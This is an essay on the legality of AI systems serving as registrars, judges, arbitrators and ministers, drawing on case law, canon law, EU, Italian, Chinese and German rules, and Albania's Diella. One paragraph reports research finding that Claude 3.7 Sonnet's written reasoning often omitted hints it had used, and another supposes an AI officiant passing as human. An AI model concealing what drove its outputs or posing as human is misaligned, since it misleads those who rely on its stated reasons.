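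Wedding officiants are not always officers. Under the Code of Virginia's *Marriage between members of religious society having no minister*, for example, authority to celebrate marriages does not make anyone an officer of the state. The doctrine matters more for registrars, sheriffs and judges.

Connecticut's highest court gave an influential account of the scope of the de facto officer doctrine in *State v. Carroll* (1871). The doctrine covers people who failed to take an oath or post a bond. It also covers people who were ineligible for the office, as long as the public did not know this. The US Supreme Court added a limit in *Norton v. Shelby County* (1886), holding that nobody can be a de facto officer of an office that does not exist. A board of commissioners in Tennessee had issued bonds, but the state's courts held that the law creating the board was unconstitutional. The bonds were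 void because the commissioners had no office to hold.

*Ryder v. United States* (1995) also limits the doctrine by protecting people who object in time. A court-martial convicted Ryder, a Coast Guard member, of drug offences. Two of the judges on his appeal panel had been appointed by a government lawyer who had no constitutional power to appoint them. Ryder objected while his case was still before them. A higher military court agreed that the appointments were invalid but upheld the panel's decision under the de facto officer doctrine. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling and gave him a new hearing before a properly appointed panel. If the doctrine defeated even timely objections, nobody would have a reason to challenge an unlawful appointment.

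*Nguyen v. United States* (2003) is the case that bears most directly on machines. A federal appeal panel had included a judge from the Northern Mariana Islands, a US territory, who served a fixed term, although the law allowed only judges with life tenure to sit on the panel. The Supreme Court set the panel's decision aside by five votes to four, even though the defendants had not objected in the appeal court. In earlier cases it had excused irregular assignments of judges because someone could have made the same assignment properly, but nobody could have properly assigned the territorial judge to this panel.

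### When the Church supplies authority

Catholic law makes the same distinction in canon 144. Suppose a visiting priest hears confessions without the faculty, the authorisation required for valid absolution, and the parishioners naturally assume he has it. The Church supplies the missing authority in cases of "common error", so his absolutions are valid. On the usual reading, the circumstances need only be ones that would mislead the community, even if few people have actually formed a mistaken belief. The canon also applies when there is serious doubt about whether the authority exists.

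The canon applies to governing power and to certain faculties, including those for confirming, hearing confessions and officiating at weddings. It does not supply ordination, even when the faithful mistakenly believe that a man is a priest. It therefore could not validate the confessions that Matthew Hood heard in Detroit without being validly ordained.

Marriage is a little different, because the official need not be ordained. Where priests and deacons are scarce, canon 1112 lets a bishop, with the necessary approvals, authorise a lay person to officiate. Under canon 1116, a couple can marry before two witnesses alone if the bride or groom is dying, or if the couple expect to have no access to an official for a month. Like Colorado, the Church therefore allows weddings without an officiant, though it does so only in hardship.

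### An AI system as registrar

Suppose a city council misreads the law and appoints an AI system as registrar. Over a year, the system conducts 400 weddings by video, and every couple makes the required declaration. A court then holds that only a human can be a registrar.

The couples have a good moral claim but a weaker legal one. A statute like Virginia's applies when a "person" professed to have authority, and software is not ordinarily a person in law. A sympathetic judge might read the word broadly, since the statute exists to protect the spouses' honest belief and these couples were no more at fault than one who trusted a bogus minister. Dutch couples would have to argue that the system was an "unauthorised registrar" under article 1:70, so that their marriages stand until a court annuls them. The state could compare the system to a foreign consul. A parliamentary paper published by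 Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications service, explains that a consul in the Netherlands cannot validly marry a couple if either of them is Dutch. The AI system seems closer to the consul, who is a genuine official of the wrong kind, because its problem is not a mistake in the paperwork.

An AI judge's acts would be harder to save. A defendant who objected at once could rely on *Ryder*, and one who objected late could still argue from *Nguyen* that nobody had the power to make the appointment. If a legislature had created a post of AI magistrate that the constitution did not allow, the magistrate would have no office to occupy under *Norton*. The best argument for upholding the acts comes from *Carroll*, which extends the doctrine to ineligible people while the public is unaware of their ineligibility. That argument works better for an AI system that passes as human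 on video than for one that discloses it is an AI, so a deceptive system's acts might be easier to save than an honest one's. A court would have good reason to resist that result, though people who relied on the deceptive system would also have the stronger claim to protection.

Canon 144 can supply a missing faculty, but it could not validate an absolution by the chatbot Father Justin, which was not a priest, however many users believed it was. An AI system officiating at a Catholic wedding would fail for a similar reason. Canon 1112 refers to lay persons, who are baptised human beings, and supplying a faculty would not make a machine one.

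The line between a flawed appointment and an impossible one depends on who can change the rules. When a court excuses a flawed appointment, it gives effect to something the rules already allowed someone to do. Excusing an impossible one would inadvertently grant a status that lawmakers had withheld. Lawmakers, however, can usually grant that status and can protect people who relied on it too early. A legislature could validate all 400 weddings, as North Carolina did for weddings conducted by mail-order ministers, and still refuse to let the system conduct more.

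A legislature that would pass a law to validate defective weddings would be much less likely to do the same for 400 criminal convictions made without a lawful judge. The couples wanted their weddings to take effect, and few other people would lose anything if they did. The defendants would want their convictions set aside, and a law confirming the convictions would deny them the hearing before a lawful judge that they should have had.

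## Judgment: whether a court needs a human judge

Lawmakers have long set rules on a judge's age and legal training, but they rarely thought to add that the judge must be human. Since 2022, authorities in China and Europe have begun to put that requirement in writing.

### What the new rules reserve

Italy has the plainest rule. Article 15 of its Law 132 of 2025 reserves to the magistrate every decision about interpreting and applying the law, weighing facts and evidence, and making orders. Courts can use AI to organise their services and handle clerical work, under Ministry of Justice rules. Rivacrugnola (2026), writing in an Italian judicial journal, describes Article 15 as making explicit a "reservation of humanity" in judging. Article 15 does not specify what happens to a judgment that breaks the rule, so an appeal court would have to decide whether it is void or merely unlawful.

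The EU AI Act is more permissive. It classifies software that helps a court interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case, as "high-risk", which brings requirements such as record-keeping and human oversight. The European Commission's examples include a program that drafts a whole judgment, with its reasoning and result, and one that drafts decisions in small claims. The Act bans neither. It comes closest to a ban in *Recital 61* (2024), which states that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". A recital helps courts interpret a law but imposes no duty by itself.

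Even the high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems used in courts.

China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, chose the strictest wording. Its *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) bar AI from deciding any case in a judge's place, regardless of technological progress, and hold whoever decides accountable. Since the ban would apply even to a highly capable system, it cannot rest on competence alone. Yet the same document encourages courts to use AI to draft legal documents and to warn when a judgment departs from the usual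 standards. A Chinese judge could therefore sign a decision that one program wrote and another checked, and would still legally be the only decision-maker. The opinions are guidance, and the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford notes that China has no dedicated legislation on AI in criminal proceedings.

### Two rulings from 2026

In August 2025 an arbitrator in Montreal decided a dispute between a clinic and a health authority. The AI tool he used had invented every legal authority he cited, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). On 22 April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled the award, apparently the first time any court had done so because of AI-generated reasoning. Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026) reports that the court gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

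The court objected that the AI tool had driven the decision when it should only have assisted, but it did not forbid arbitrators to use AI. The legal blog Administrative Law Matters treats the tool's role in the decision as a basic problem of delegation, since the parties had appointed the arbitrator and not ChatGPT. The rabbi Rava took much the same view of men told to write a bill of divorce. On this reasoning, an AI-written award with perfect citations would also be defective, though probably nobody would have noticed the defect.

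A South African High Court case, *FJL v TGO* (2026), came closer to a ruling about judges. Three judges heard an appeal against an acting judge's decision in a dispute over keeping two children at their private school. The appellant had found 11 discrepancies in the decision, including a nonexistent case that it cited five times, according to Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge*. In a separate concurring opinion, Judge Opperman thought AI was the most plausible source of the fictitious case. But the acting judge had not had a chance to respond, so Opperman made no finding and sent the matter to the professional regulator.

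Opperman explained that if a machine had been found to be the true decision-maker, the appellant would have lost the constitutional right to a hearing before a court, and the acting judge would have broken the oath of office. City Lawyer quotes four supporting reasons. Three of them mostly restate the conclusion: judicial power belongs to human judges, they cannot delegate the duty to decide, and litigants are entitled to human adjudication. The fourth, that outsourcing the reasoning would undermine judicial accountability, is a real argument and needs testing.

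### The one who decides must hear

The duty not to hand over a decision is much older than computers. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), livestock agents at the Kansas City stockyards challenged an order by the US Secretary of Agriculture that capped their charges, alleging that he had signed it without hearing or reading the evidence. The Supreme Court held that the order would be invalid if this were true, because "the one who decides must hear."

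The Court's ruling allowed the Secretary to miss testimony. An examiner could take the evidence and assistants could sift and analyse it, as long as the Secretary himself considered it before deciding. German civil procedure is stricter with judges. Under section 309 of the Code of Civil Procedure, only judges who attended the hearing on which a judgment is based may give it.

When the stockyards dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, the Court said that the agents' lawyers should never have questioned the Secretary about how he reached his decision, because nobody may question a judge that way either. So although a decision-maker has a duty to consider the evidence, outsiders can rarely check whether he has done so. The arbitrator in Montreal was an exception, because the invented cases he cited revealed his failure.

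The hearing rule requires whoever decides a case to have heard it, but does not specify who may decide. An AI judge could satisfy the rule rather easily, since it could read every page of a record that a busy official would skim. The rule is a bigger obstacle to a human who signs an AI's decision without considering the evidence.

### Volokh's blind test

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, argues that we should choose judges by the quality of their opinions, however those opinions are produced. He proposes a contest named after John Henry, the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. Ten ordinary judges and a computer program might each write opinions in the same ten cases, and ten experts would then assess the opinions without knowing who wrote which. The program would pass if it did at least as well as the average judge.

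The program only has to match an average judge, because a court that hires a judge usually gets an average one. For a supreme court, the program would be compared with the experienced appeal judges who are normally candidates.

Volokh measures quality by persuasiveness. A program that can write a persuasive brief for either side can write the best opinion for each possible result, compare them, and issue the most persuasive one. If the experts find that opinion convincing, he reasons, they have in effect concluded that the result is right. He would introduce such systems first as interpreters and brief-writers, then as staff attorneys who draft opinions. If judges kept adopting the drafts, the system could become the decision-maker. He sets a different test for finding facts, worries about hacking, and accepts that the change would probably require constitutional amendments. So he does not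 claim that passing the test would itself make a program a judge.

An opinion can persuade by leaving out an awkward fact or inventing a helpful case, so experts judging persuasiveness would need the whole file and time to check the citations. This flaw can be fixed, so it is not a reason to reject the test. Repeated errors are harder to deal with. If one judge misreads a tax statute, the judge in the next courtroom may still read it correctly, but a single program installed in every courtroom would misread it everywhere. Such an error would probably not show up in ten test cases and would be hard to see in an average score. Courts that adopted such a program would need more appeals to start with, preferably heard by judges who did not use the same program.

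### Reasons given and reasons held

Ebrahimi Afrouzi defended AI judges against the role-reversibility objection but later argued against them on other grounds. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2024) concedes to Volokh that an AI's judgments might one day be indistinguishable from a human's, but argues that they would still be defective.

Suppose a Martian physicist can predict every word a human judge would write by calculating the movements of all the particles in the universe. People appoint the Martian as a judge, and it orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the true answer is that the particles were arranged so that a human judge's printer would have printed that order. This explains the order but gives Tom no reason to pay. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks the same is true of AI judges, whose decisions are based on statistical correlations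 instead of particle movements. They can also print legal reasons, but those reasons are not the basis of the decision.

How a result is reached does not matter for an economic forecast, which needs only to be accurate. It matters in court partly because the law often allows several defensible results. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that in such cases a result is right partly because someone reached it by weighing reasons. If an AI produced the result, having a human judge justify it afresh might meet this requirement, but would make the AI unnecessary.

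One objection is that a human judge's brain is also a physical mechanism. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that judges reason at the level of conscious thought, whatever their neurons are doing, whereas an algorithm has no level above its statistics. That claim about algorithms is an assumption, and Volokh need not accept it. If reasoning can arise from neurons, it takes further argument to show that it cannot arise from computation.

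An experiment also makes the contrast look less clear. Spamann and Klöhn gave 31 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war crimes case. They varied whether a precedent favoured the defendant and whether the defendant was sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. The precedent made no detectable difference, but the rate at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but not the defendant's character.

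Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model followed the precedent and ignored the sympathetic details, as law students had done in an earlier version of the experiment. They tried various prompts to make it decide more like the judges, but none worked. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), they gave the newer GPT-5 a car-accident case that 61 federal judges had decided in another experiment. GPT-5 reached the result the law called for every time, compared with about half the time for the judges. But some of those judges were applying a flexible standard, so not every departure was a mistake.

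These results do not prove that the models decided for the reasons they gave, because a model's stated reasons, like a judge's, can omit what influenced the decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) slipped hints about the answers into test questions. When Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. But the judges in the war crimes experiment apparently failed Ebrahimi Afrouzi's requirement as well, and nobody would call their real judgments void for that reason. American appeal courts often uphold a correct result that a trial judge reached for the wrong reasons. Some states call this the "tipsy coachman" rule, after a drunk coach driver who still gets the passenger home.

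Written reasons are useful even if they did not cause the decision, because the losing party can challenge them on appeal and lawyers in later cases can hold the court to them. An AI's reasons could serve both purposes. But if Ebrahimi Afrouzi is right about the technology, they could not assure Tom that somebody weighed his side before ruling against him.

### Dignity, of the judge and of the judged

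In *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, Tamez and Symons, two philosophers at the University of Kansas, worry about the dignity of the judicial office. They describe it as a kind of social standing that can rise or fall, unlike the dignity that every human being has and cannot lose. Judges earn this standing partly by giving reasons for their decisions. Judges who rely on opaque software may lose the habit of thinking a case through, and the public may stop respecting them. Tamez and Symons want AI to support judges' reasoning without replacing it. Schlegel, a judge, makes the same point in *Judges Using AI Wrongly Is Not Just a Problem*, writing that judges "are not editors of machine output".

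A litigant could answer that courts do not exist to maintain the standing of judges. Hand-weavers also lost standing, and few people think that was a reason to ban power looms. Tamez and Symons allow that a loss of dignity can be good for some roles. Their argument works better as a warning about courts where judges keep their office but leave the reasoning to software than as an objection to openly automated courts.

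A stronger argument is based on the defendant's dignity. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka argues that someone facing life in prison deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what that means for a human life. This objection would remain even if the AI were unbiased and every expert agreed with its decision. It is the purest example of judgment, one of the five reasons for requiring a person.

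The best reply is that human courts often fail to provide this. A judge with forty cases on the morning list may give each defendant a few minutes and little thought. A defendant might also prefer the court less likely to convict an innocent person, and it would be odd to refuse that choice for the sake of the defendant's own dignity. Susienka argues for a right to a human decision in some high-stakes cases, but a defendant can usually waive a right, as many American defendants waive a jury. Susienka answers that people who hand such decisions to machines also degrade themselves, by giving up responsibility for one another, and that a defendant cannot consent to that on everyone else's behalf. The hardest question in Susienka's argument is whether this is a good enough reason to override a defendant who wants the machine. Susienka would leave the scope of the right to public debate.

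In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia had people read about legal proceedings and rate their fairness. The proceedings differed in whether the judge was human or an AI, whether the party got a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable. People rated human judges as fairer on average, but they rated an AI that held a hearing and gave an interpretable decision about as fair as a human who did neither. The preference for human judges seemed to come more from doubts about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness than from a feeling that it would not understand the litigant.

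That is some evidence that most people's objection rests on competence and would fade as systems improved, but it is limited because the participants were reading about other people's cases and had nothing at stake. In an exploratory survey, Barysė and Sarel (2024) found that people thought algorithms were fairer for gathering information than for later stages of a case. Neither study can refute Susienka's claim, because it is about what people deserve rather than what they object to.

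### Facts and values

In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) separates questions of fact from questions of judgment. He would let the most accurate system diagnose a tumour, because whether it is cancerous is a question of fact. The question of how to balance one person's right to play music against a neighbour's right to quiet has no factual answer, and he thinks such judgments will probably remain with humans. People would make the rules, machines would apply them, and people would decide the hard cases.

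Courts decide questions of fact and value together. A judge deciding whether a driver took reasonable care has to find out how fast the car was going and also settle how much risk drivers may impose on others. Leaving only the hard cases to human judges would still require someone to identify those cases. A dispute over a late rent payment looks routine until someone notices that the tenant was in hospital, and a machine that missed the importance of this would not refer the case to a judge.

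Schneier's line would also upset the usual arrangement in common-law countries, where juries of ordinary citizens find the facts. If fact-finding is what machines do best, they should replace the jury before any other part of the court. But many people would give up the jury last, which suggests they value it for more than accuracy.

Schneier could reply that he meant to sort the questions within a case, not whole cases. A machine could estimate the car's speed, and a person could decide whether that speed was reasonable. This division is sensible, but it is close to what the Italian law forbids, since article 15 also reserves the assessment of facts to the magistrate. But the absence of a right answer shows only that whoever or whatever chooses needs the authority to do so, not that a human must choose. A legislature has that authority because people elect it, whereas a judge has it because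 the law confers it, and in principle the law could confer it on a machine.

### How judges answer for their decisions

People usually cannot sue a judge over a ruling, which weakens the objection, often made, that a machine cannot be accountable because nobody can sue it. In 1971 an Indiana judge, Harold Stump, approved a mother's request to have her fifteen-year-old daughter sterilised. He held no hearing and appointed nobody to speak for the girl. The doctors told her she was having her appendix out. She learned the truth after she married and could not conceive, and she sued Stump. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978) the US Supreme Court held that he was immune, because approving the request was a judicial act and no law clearly put it outside his jurisdiction.

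Courts grant this immunity so that judges can decide cases without fear that the losing side will sue them. Judges are therefore held accountable mainly through published reasons, appeals, publicity and, rarely, removal from office. The US Senate has removed only eight federal judges in its history.

An AI system could write reasons for its decisions, and a higher court could reverse those decisions, but appeal depends on the reasons being honest enough to check. James Mixon, a managing attorney at the California Court of Appeal, argues in *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map* (2026) that review becomes impossible when a decision rests on cases that do not exist. He would reverse every such decision without asking whether the invented cases affected the result, a rule that would work equally well for decisions by humans and machines.

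Publicity might even work better for an AI judge than for a human one. In 2025 two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out errors. They admitted their staff's use of AI only after a senator wrote to ask. Nobody could have rerun those judges' deliberations, but an auditor could give an AI judge the same case a thousand times, changing only the defendant's name or race, and publish the results. The Supreme Court's 1941 ruling in the stockyards dispute protects human decision-makers from such intrusive scrutiny.

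Removing an AI judge is not comparable to removing a human one. A judge who loses office suffers for it, and other judges take note. Withdrawing a program prevents further errors, but it probably is not a consequence for the program in Bovens's sense. The more practical danger is that an AI judge would be too easy to remove. Constitutions make it hard to dismiss judges so that a government cannot punish them for ruling against it. A ministry or supplier that could update an AI judge overnight could change how every future case came out, without dismissing anyone or explaining why. A state would have to give up control over the software's maintenance before it could trust such a judge with cases against the state.

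### When the parties choose the decider

Arbitrators decide disputes because the parties have agreed to let them, so much of the argument for human judges based on democratic self-government does not apply to arbitration. Volokh suggests trying out AI judges there. If the parties in Montreal had chosen ChatGPT themselves, they could not have complained that the arbitrator handed their case to it, but the award would still have been full of invented law.

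In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties agree to settle on documents alone. The system summarises each side's claims, lets the parties correct the summary, and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft and issues the award, so a person still holds the office. A startup, Fortuna-Insights, did without a human arbitrator. Its founders, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, argue in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It.* (2025) that American courts should enforce its awards because arbitration is a matter of contract. The Federal Arbitration Act lends them some support because it does not define an arbitrator. But Congress plainly had people in mind, since the Act lets courts set awards aside for an arbitrator's corruption, evident partiality or misconduct.

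Many arbitrations also rest on weak consent. Two building firms can compare an AI arbitrator with a human one and negotiate the choice, but a customer who clicks "I agree" on a phone contract has not chosen an arbitrator. Recital 61 of the EU AI Act makes no exception for consent, and would treat systems that help decide such disputes as high-risk whenever the outcome has legal effects for the parties.

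Under article 1450 of the French Code of Civil Procedure, only a natural person with full legal capacity can serve as an arbitrator in a domestic case. If the parties name a company, it can organise the arbitration but cannot decide the dispute. Two French builders with a local dispute must therefore have a human arbitrator, even if both would prefer a machine. The Code does not extend this rule to international arbitration, so a French exporter and a foreign customer may be free to choose a machine.

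## Delegation: what ministers and officials can hand to a machine

Judges and arbitrators have to decide their cases themselves, but ministers could not govern that way. A minister is responsible for many thousands of decisions a year about pensions, visas and planning, and never sees most of the files. Lawyers have therefore had to work out what a public authority can delegate, and legislatures have since extended some of those rules to computers.

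Delegation can transfer the work, the power to decide, or the duty to answer for the decision. Suppose a statute lets a transport minister grant taxi licences. If a program checks the applicants' driving records, the minister has delegated only work. If the minister authorises a city council to grant the licences, the power to decide moves too, and the duty to answer may or may not move with it. When a driver with a violent past attacks a passenger, parliament may want an explanation from the minister, the council or both.

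### A delegate may not delegate

Under the old legal maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, a delegate cannot delegate further. A legislature that gives a power to a particular body presumably chose that body for a reason, so the body must use the power itself unless the legislation expressly or implicitly allows otherwise. The rabbi Rava applied similar logic to men whom a husband had told to write a bill of divorce.

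In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), a local board in London had the power to discipline dock workers, but it left suspensions to its port manager. The Court of Appeal held that the suspensions he imposed were void. The workers did not have to show that he had treated them unfairly or that the board would have decided differently.

A board that adopted whatever a program recommended would have the same problem, even if every recommendation were right. If the program only sorted the files and the board then considered them, the board would have handed over work but kept its power. A board that approves recommendations without checking them falls between these cases and keeps its power in form only.

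### Carltona

During the Second World War, the British government requisitioned a food factory owned by a company called Carltona. The company argued that the order was invalid because a senior civil servant had made the decision and the responsible minister had never considered it. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal rejected this argument. Lord Greene, the presiding judge, reasoned that ministers have far too many functions to perform personally, so an official's decision counts as the minister's own. The minister answers to Parliament for that decision, and for leaving an important matter to someone too junior.

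The Carltona principle avoids the maxim because the minister keeps the legal power and the duty to answer, even though the official does the work and in practice makes the choice.

Parliament can require a minister to make a decision personally. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from internment in Northern Ireland in the 1970s. A junior minister had considered the order detaining him, but the court held that Parliament had meant the Secretary of State to consider such orders personally. Adams's detention was therefore unlawful, so he could not be guilty of trying to escape from lawful custody. In 2023 Parliament passed a law that treated such orders as valid after all, so legislatures sometimes fix defects in authority retrospectively, even when people were detained as a result.

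Lord Greene's reasons seem to apply quite well to computers. The volume of decisions is larger than ever, and a minister can answer to Parliament for a program as easily as for an official they have never met. But Lord Greene was describing civil servants, who belong to a chain of command, can refer a troubling case upwards, and can lose their jobs. A court would be taking a considerable step if it treated a program's decisions as the minister's own without legislation.

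### Letting a computer decide

In section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, Parliament allowed the Secretary of State's social security decisions to be made by an officer acting under his authority or by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The drafters apparently doubted that the Carltona principle alone would cover a computer, though they may only have wanted to remove any uncertainty.

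The officer is responsible for the computer's operation but does not have to look at each award. A claimant who disagrees can ask the department to reconsider and then appeal to a tribunal, as with an official's decision. The Secretary of State still has to defend the outcome the computer produces.

In 2020 a minister had to answer in court for the design of an automated system, although no official had chosen to treat the people affected badly. The system calculated Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. Four single mothers received their wages near the end of each month. When payday came early because of a weekend or holiday, the system counted two salaries in one assessment period and none in the next, so their benefit swung sharply. The Secretary of State argued that changing the system would be expensive and difficult, but in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions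 v Johnson* the Court of Appeal held that the failure to provide for such cases was irrational.

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act (VwVfG) has allowed an authority to issue a fully automated administrative act only if a legal rule permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". Discretion is a choice between lawful outcomes, such as whether to close a dangerous restaurant or give its owner another month. A margin of assessment exists where courts leave an evaluation, such as an examiner's mark, largely to the authority.

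Separate rules cover tax and social benefits. A German tax office can assess a return automatically unless there is reason for an official to look at it. Taxpayers can provide such a reason by describing unusual circumstances in a field on the form set aside for them.

The German rule in section 35a fits the idea that competence is enough when a decision has one right answer. But it still allows machines to make some decisions that a layperson would call judgment. German lawyers treat many vague terms, such as "reliable" when applied to a trader, as having a single correct application that courts can check in full. A legislature could therefore let a machine decide whether someone is reliable without conflicting with section 35a, but letting it make even a small choice about extending a deadline would conflict.

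The British provision has no such restriction. It lets Parliament and the department choose which benefit decisions are suitable for automation, and relies on appeals to catch errors. Germany's approach does more to prevent bad decisions, but it depends on lawmakers being able to identify in advance which decisions involve discretion.

### The letter nobody decided to send

No comparable rule covered the Australian tax office when it wrote to Joseph Pintarich in December 2014. The Federal Court of Australia set out the facts in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Pintarich owed about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest, and his accountant had asked the office to waive the interest. The Commissioner of Taxation held the statutory power to do so and had delegated it to a Deputy Commissioner. The Deputy Commissioner had authorised Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, to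 use the power in the Deputy Commissioner's name.

Celantano spoke to Pintarich and his accountant, then keyed information into a template for bulk letters. The system produced a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and stating that this "payout figure" included interest. The sum was about $318,000 less than the amount on the office's latest statement. Celantano had not read the letter before it went out and could not explain how the sentence about interest got into it.

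Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him it had made a mistake, and in May 2016 it waived only a small part of the interest. He argued that the office had already used its waiver power in 2014 and could not use it again.

The trial judge ruled against him. As AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains, the judge found no sign of the deliberation or analysis needed to waive the interest. On appeal, all three judges accepted that the letter, read naturally, promised to settle the whole debt. Two of them, Moshinsky and Derrington, still held that there had been no decision, because nobody in the tax office had reached the conclusion the letter expressed. In their view, making a decision generally involves reaching a conclusion through a mental process and then expressing it outwardly.

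The third judge, Kerr, dissented. He agreed that decisions usually involve a mental process, but thought this was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He would have asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. A tax demand from a dog catcher would fail this test, but Celantano had been doing his job. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error, and signs it without checking. That official would not be allowed to disown the letter.

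The disagreement resembles the one about intention in the sacraments. Kerr, like Aquinas, would let the outward words supply the intention, whereas the majority required an actual intention. Pintarich is also rather like the case of the couple in Zwolle, because in both the official had authority but part of the act was missing.

The majority's best argument is that the statute lets the Commissioner waive this kind of interest only if satisfied of certain things, for example that a waiver would be fair and reasonable. If a stray sentence in a template could waive tax, a software fault could give away public money without anyone having considered it. Kerr replied that the law already deals with mistaken decisions, since an agency can sometimes treat a seriously defective one as invalid and decide again. The tax office chose instead to argue that there had been no decision at all.

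Kerr's view seems stronger. Under his rule, an agency would have to justify withdrawing a mistaken letter, whereas the majority let it disown the letter by pointing to what its officer had been thinking, which the recipient could not know. Kerr also noted that the bank might have lent money it would have refused without the letter. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair but thought such cases would be rare. Kerr doubted they would be rare, given how much agencies now rely on automation.

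The majority's view would cause more trouble where no official is involved. If software sent a demand on its own, that would presumably not be a decision either, unless a statute made it one. The recipient might then have no decision for a court to review, though he could argue that the demand had no legal force. Some Australian legislation fills this gap. Kerr cited section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011, which treats a computer program's decision as the agency's own.

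The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018. The Tax Institute (2018), which reported the refusal, found the argument over what counts as a decision of little practical help in running a modern tax system. Pressure for reform came instead from Robodebt, a government scheme that used averaged income data to claim repayments from welfare recipients. The scheme turned out to be unlawful, and in 2023 a royal commission recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on one in November 2024, but the consultation did not itself change the rule in *Pintarich*.

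### Diella

Albania appeared to go much further in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister who would clean up public procurement. Diella had started out as a digital assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal, according to Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI, ended up...*

The legal documents were more modest. President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama as prime minister in a decree of 12 September and appointed the cabinet in a second decree, dated 15 September. Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister* reports that the opposition immediately called the arrangement unconstitutional. But the disputed clauses made Rama responsible for setting up the "virtual minister" and for its functioning. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* describes how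 Rama gave up his own speaking time when Diella addressed parliament, explaining that the decree made Diella part of his responsibilities.

Thirty-nine deputies from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike the clauses down. According to JavaNews.al's *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026), they argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility found in neither the constitution nor any law. They also claimed breaches of the separation of powers and the rules for appointing ministers. According to Startmag, the underlying worry was that the government was delegating public tasks to a mechanism that could not take responsibility for its choices.

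On 8 October 2026 the court, which had never considered AI before, rejected the request by a majority. In its announcement, printed in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), the court began by stating that using AI cannot change the constitutional order of public powers, responsibility and accountability, and that a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace those powers.

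The court then considered three kinds of case it might have heard, and found that the deputies' request did not qualify as any of them:

- The court can review normative acts, meaning general rules. The clauses affected only the prime minister and created no new powers or structures by themselves.
- It can settle disputes over powers between branches of the state. The deputies were not a party to any such dispute, and nobody had taken a power away from them.
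- It can review whether holders of constitutional offices are eligible and properly appointed. Despite the wording of the decrees, there was no actual office-holder to review.

The decrees therefore stayed in force (Albanian Daily News, *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment*, 2026), but the court did not hold that they were constitutional.

The court published its full reasons on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the court's description of the virtual minister, Diella, as an AI program that is not a natural person, has no legal capacity and holds no rights of its own. The constitutional rules on who can be a minister therefore do not apply to it. Nor does it head a ministry, since it has no organisation, assets or legal responsibility of its own. The court called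 Diella an instrument for processing data in procurement and tendering. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented, arguing that the court should have struck down the clauses as incompatible with the constitution.

The deputies lost partly because the court agreed with them that software cannot be a minister. On its reasoning, Diella can help an official award a contract, but if no official awards it, there is no award. The result is the same as in *Norton v. Shelby County*, where the commissioners had no office to hold, but the Albanian court reached it before anyone had tried to rely on Diella's signature. The court's general statement about tools is weaker authority than it sounds, because the court could have rejected the request without it.

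The finding on eligibility is uncomfortable because rules on who may be a minister exist to control who gets into government. If they do not apply to software because software is not a person, a prime minister can call a program a minister without putting it through any of the checks a human candidate would face. The title carries no legal power, so the majority could answer that it is harmless. But officials and bidders may treat the recommendations of a "minister" as final, and Diella would then have something like the status, in Searle's sense, that the court says it lacks.

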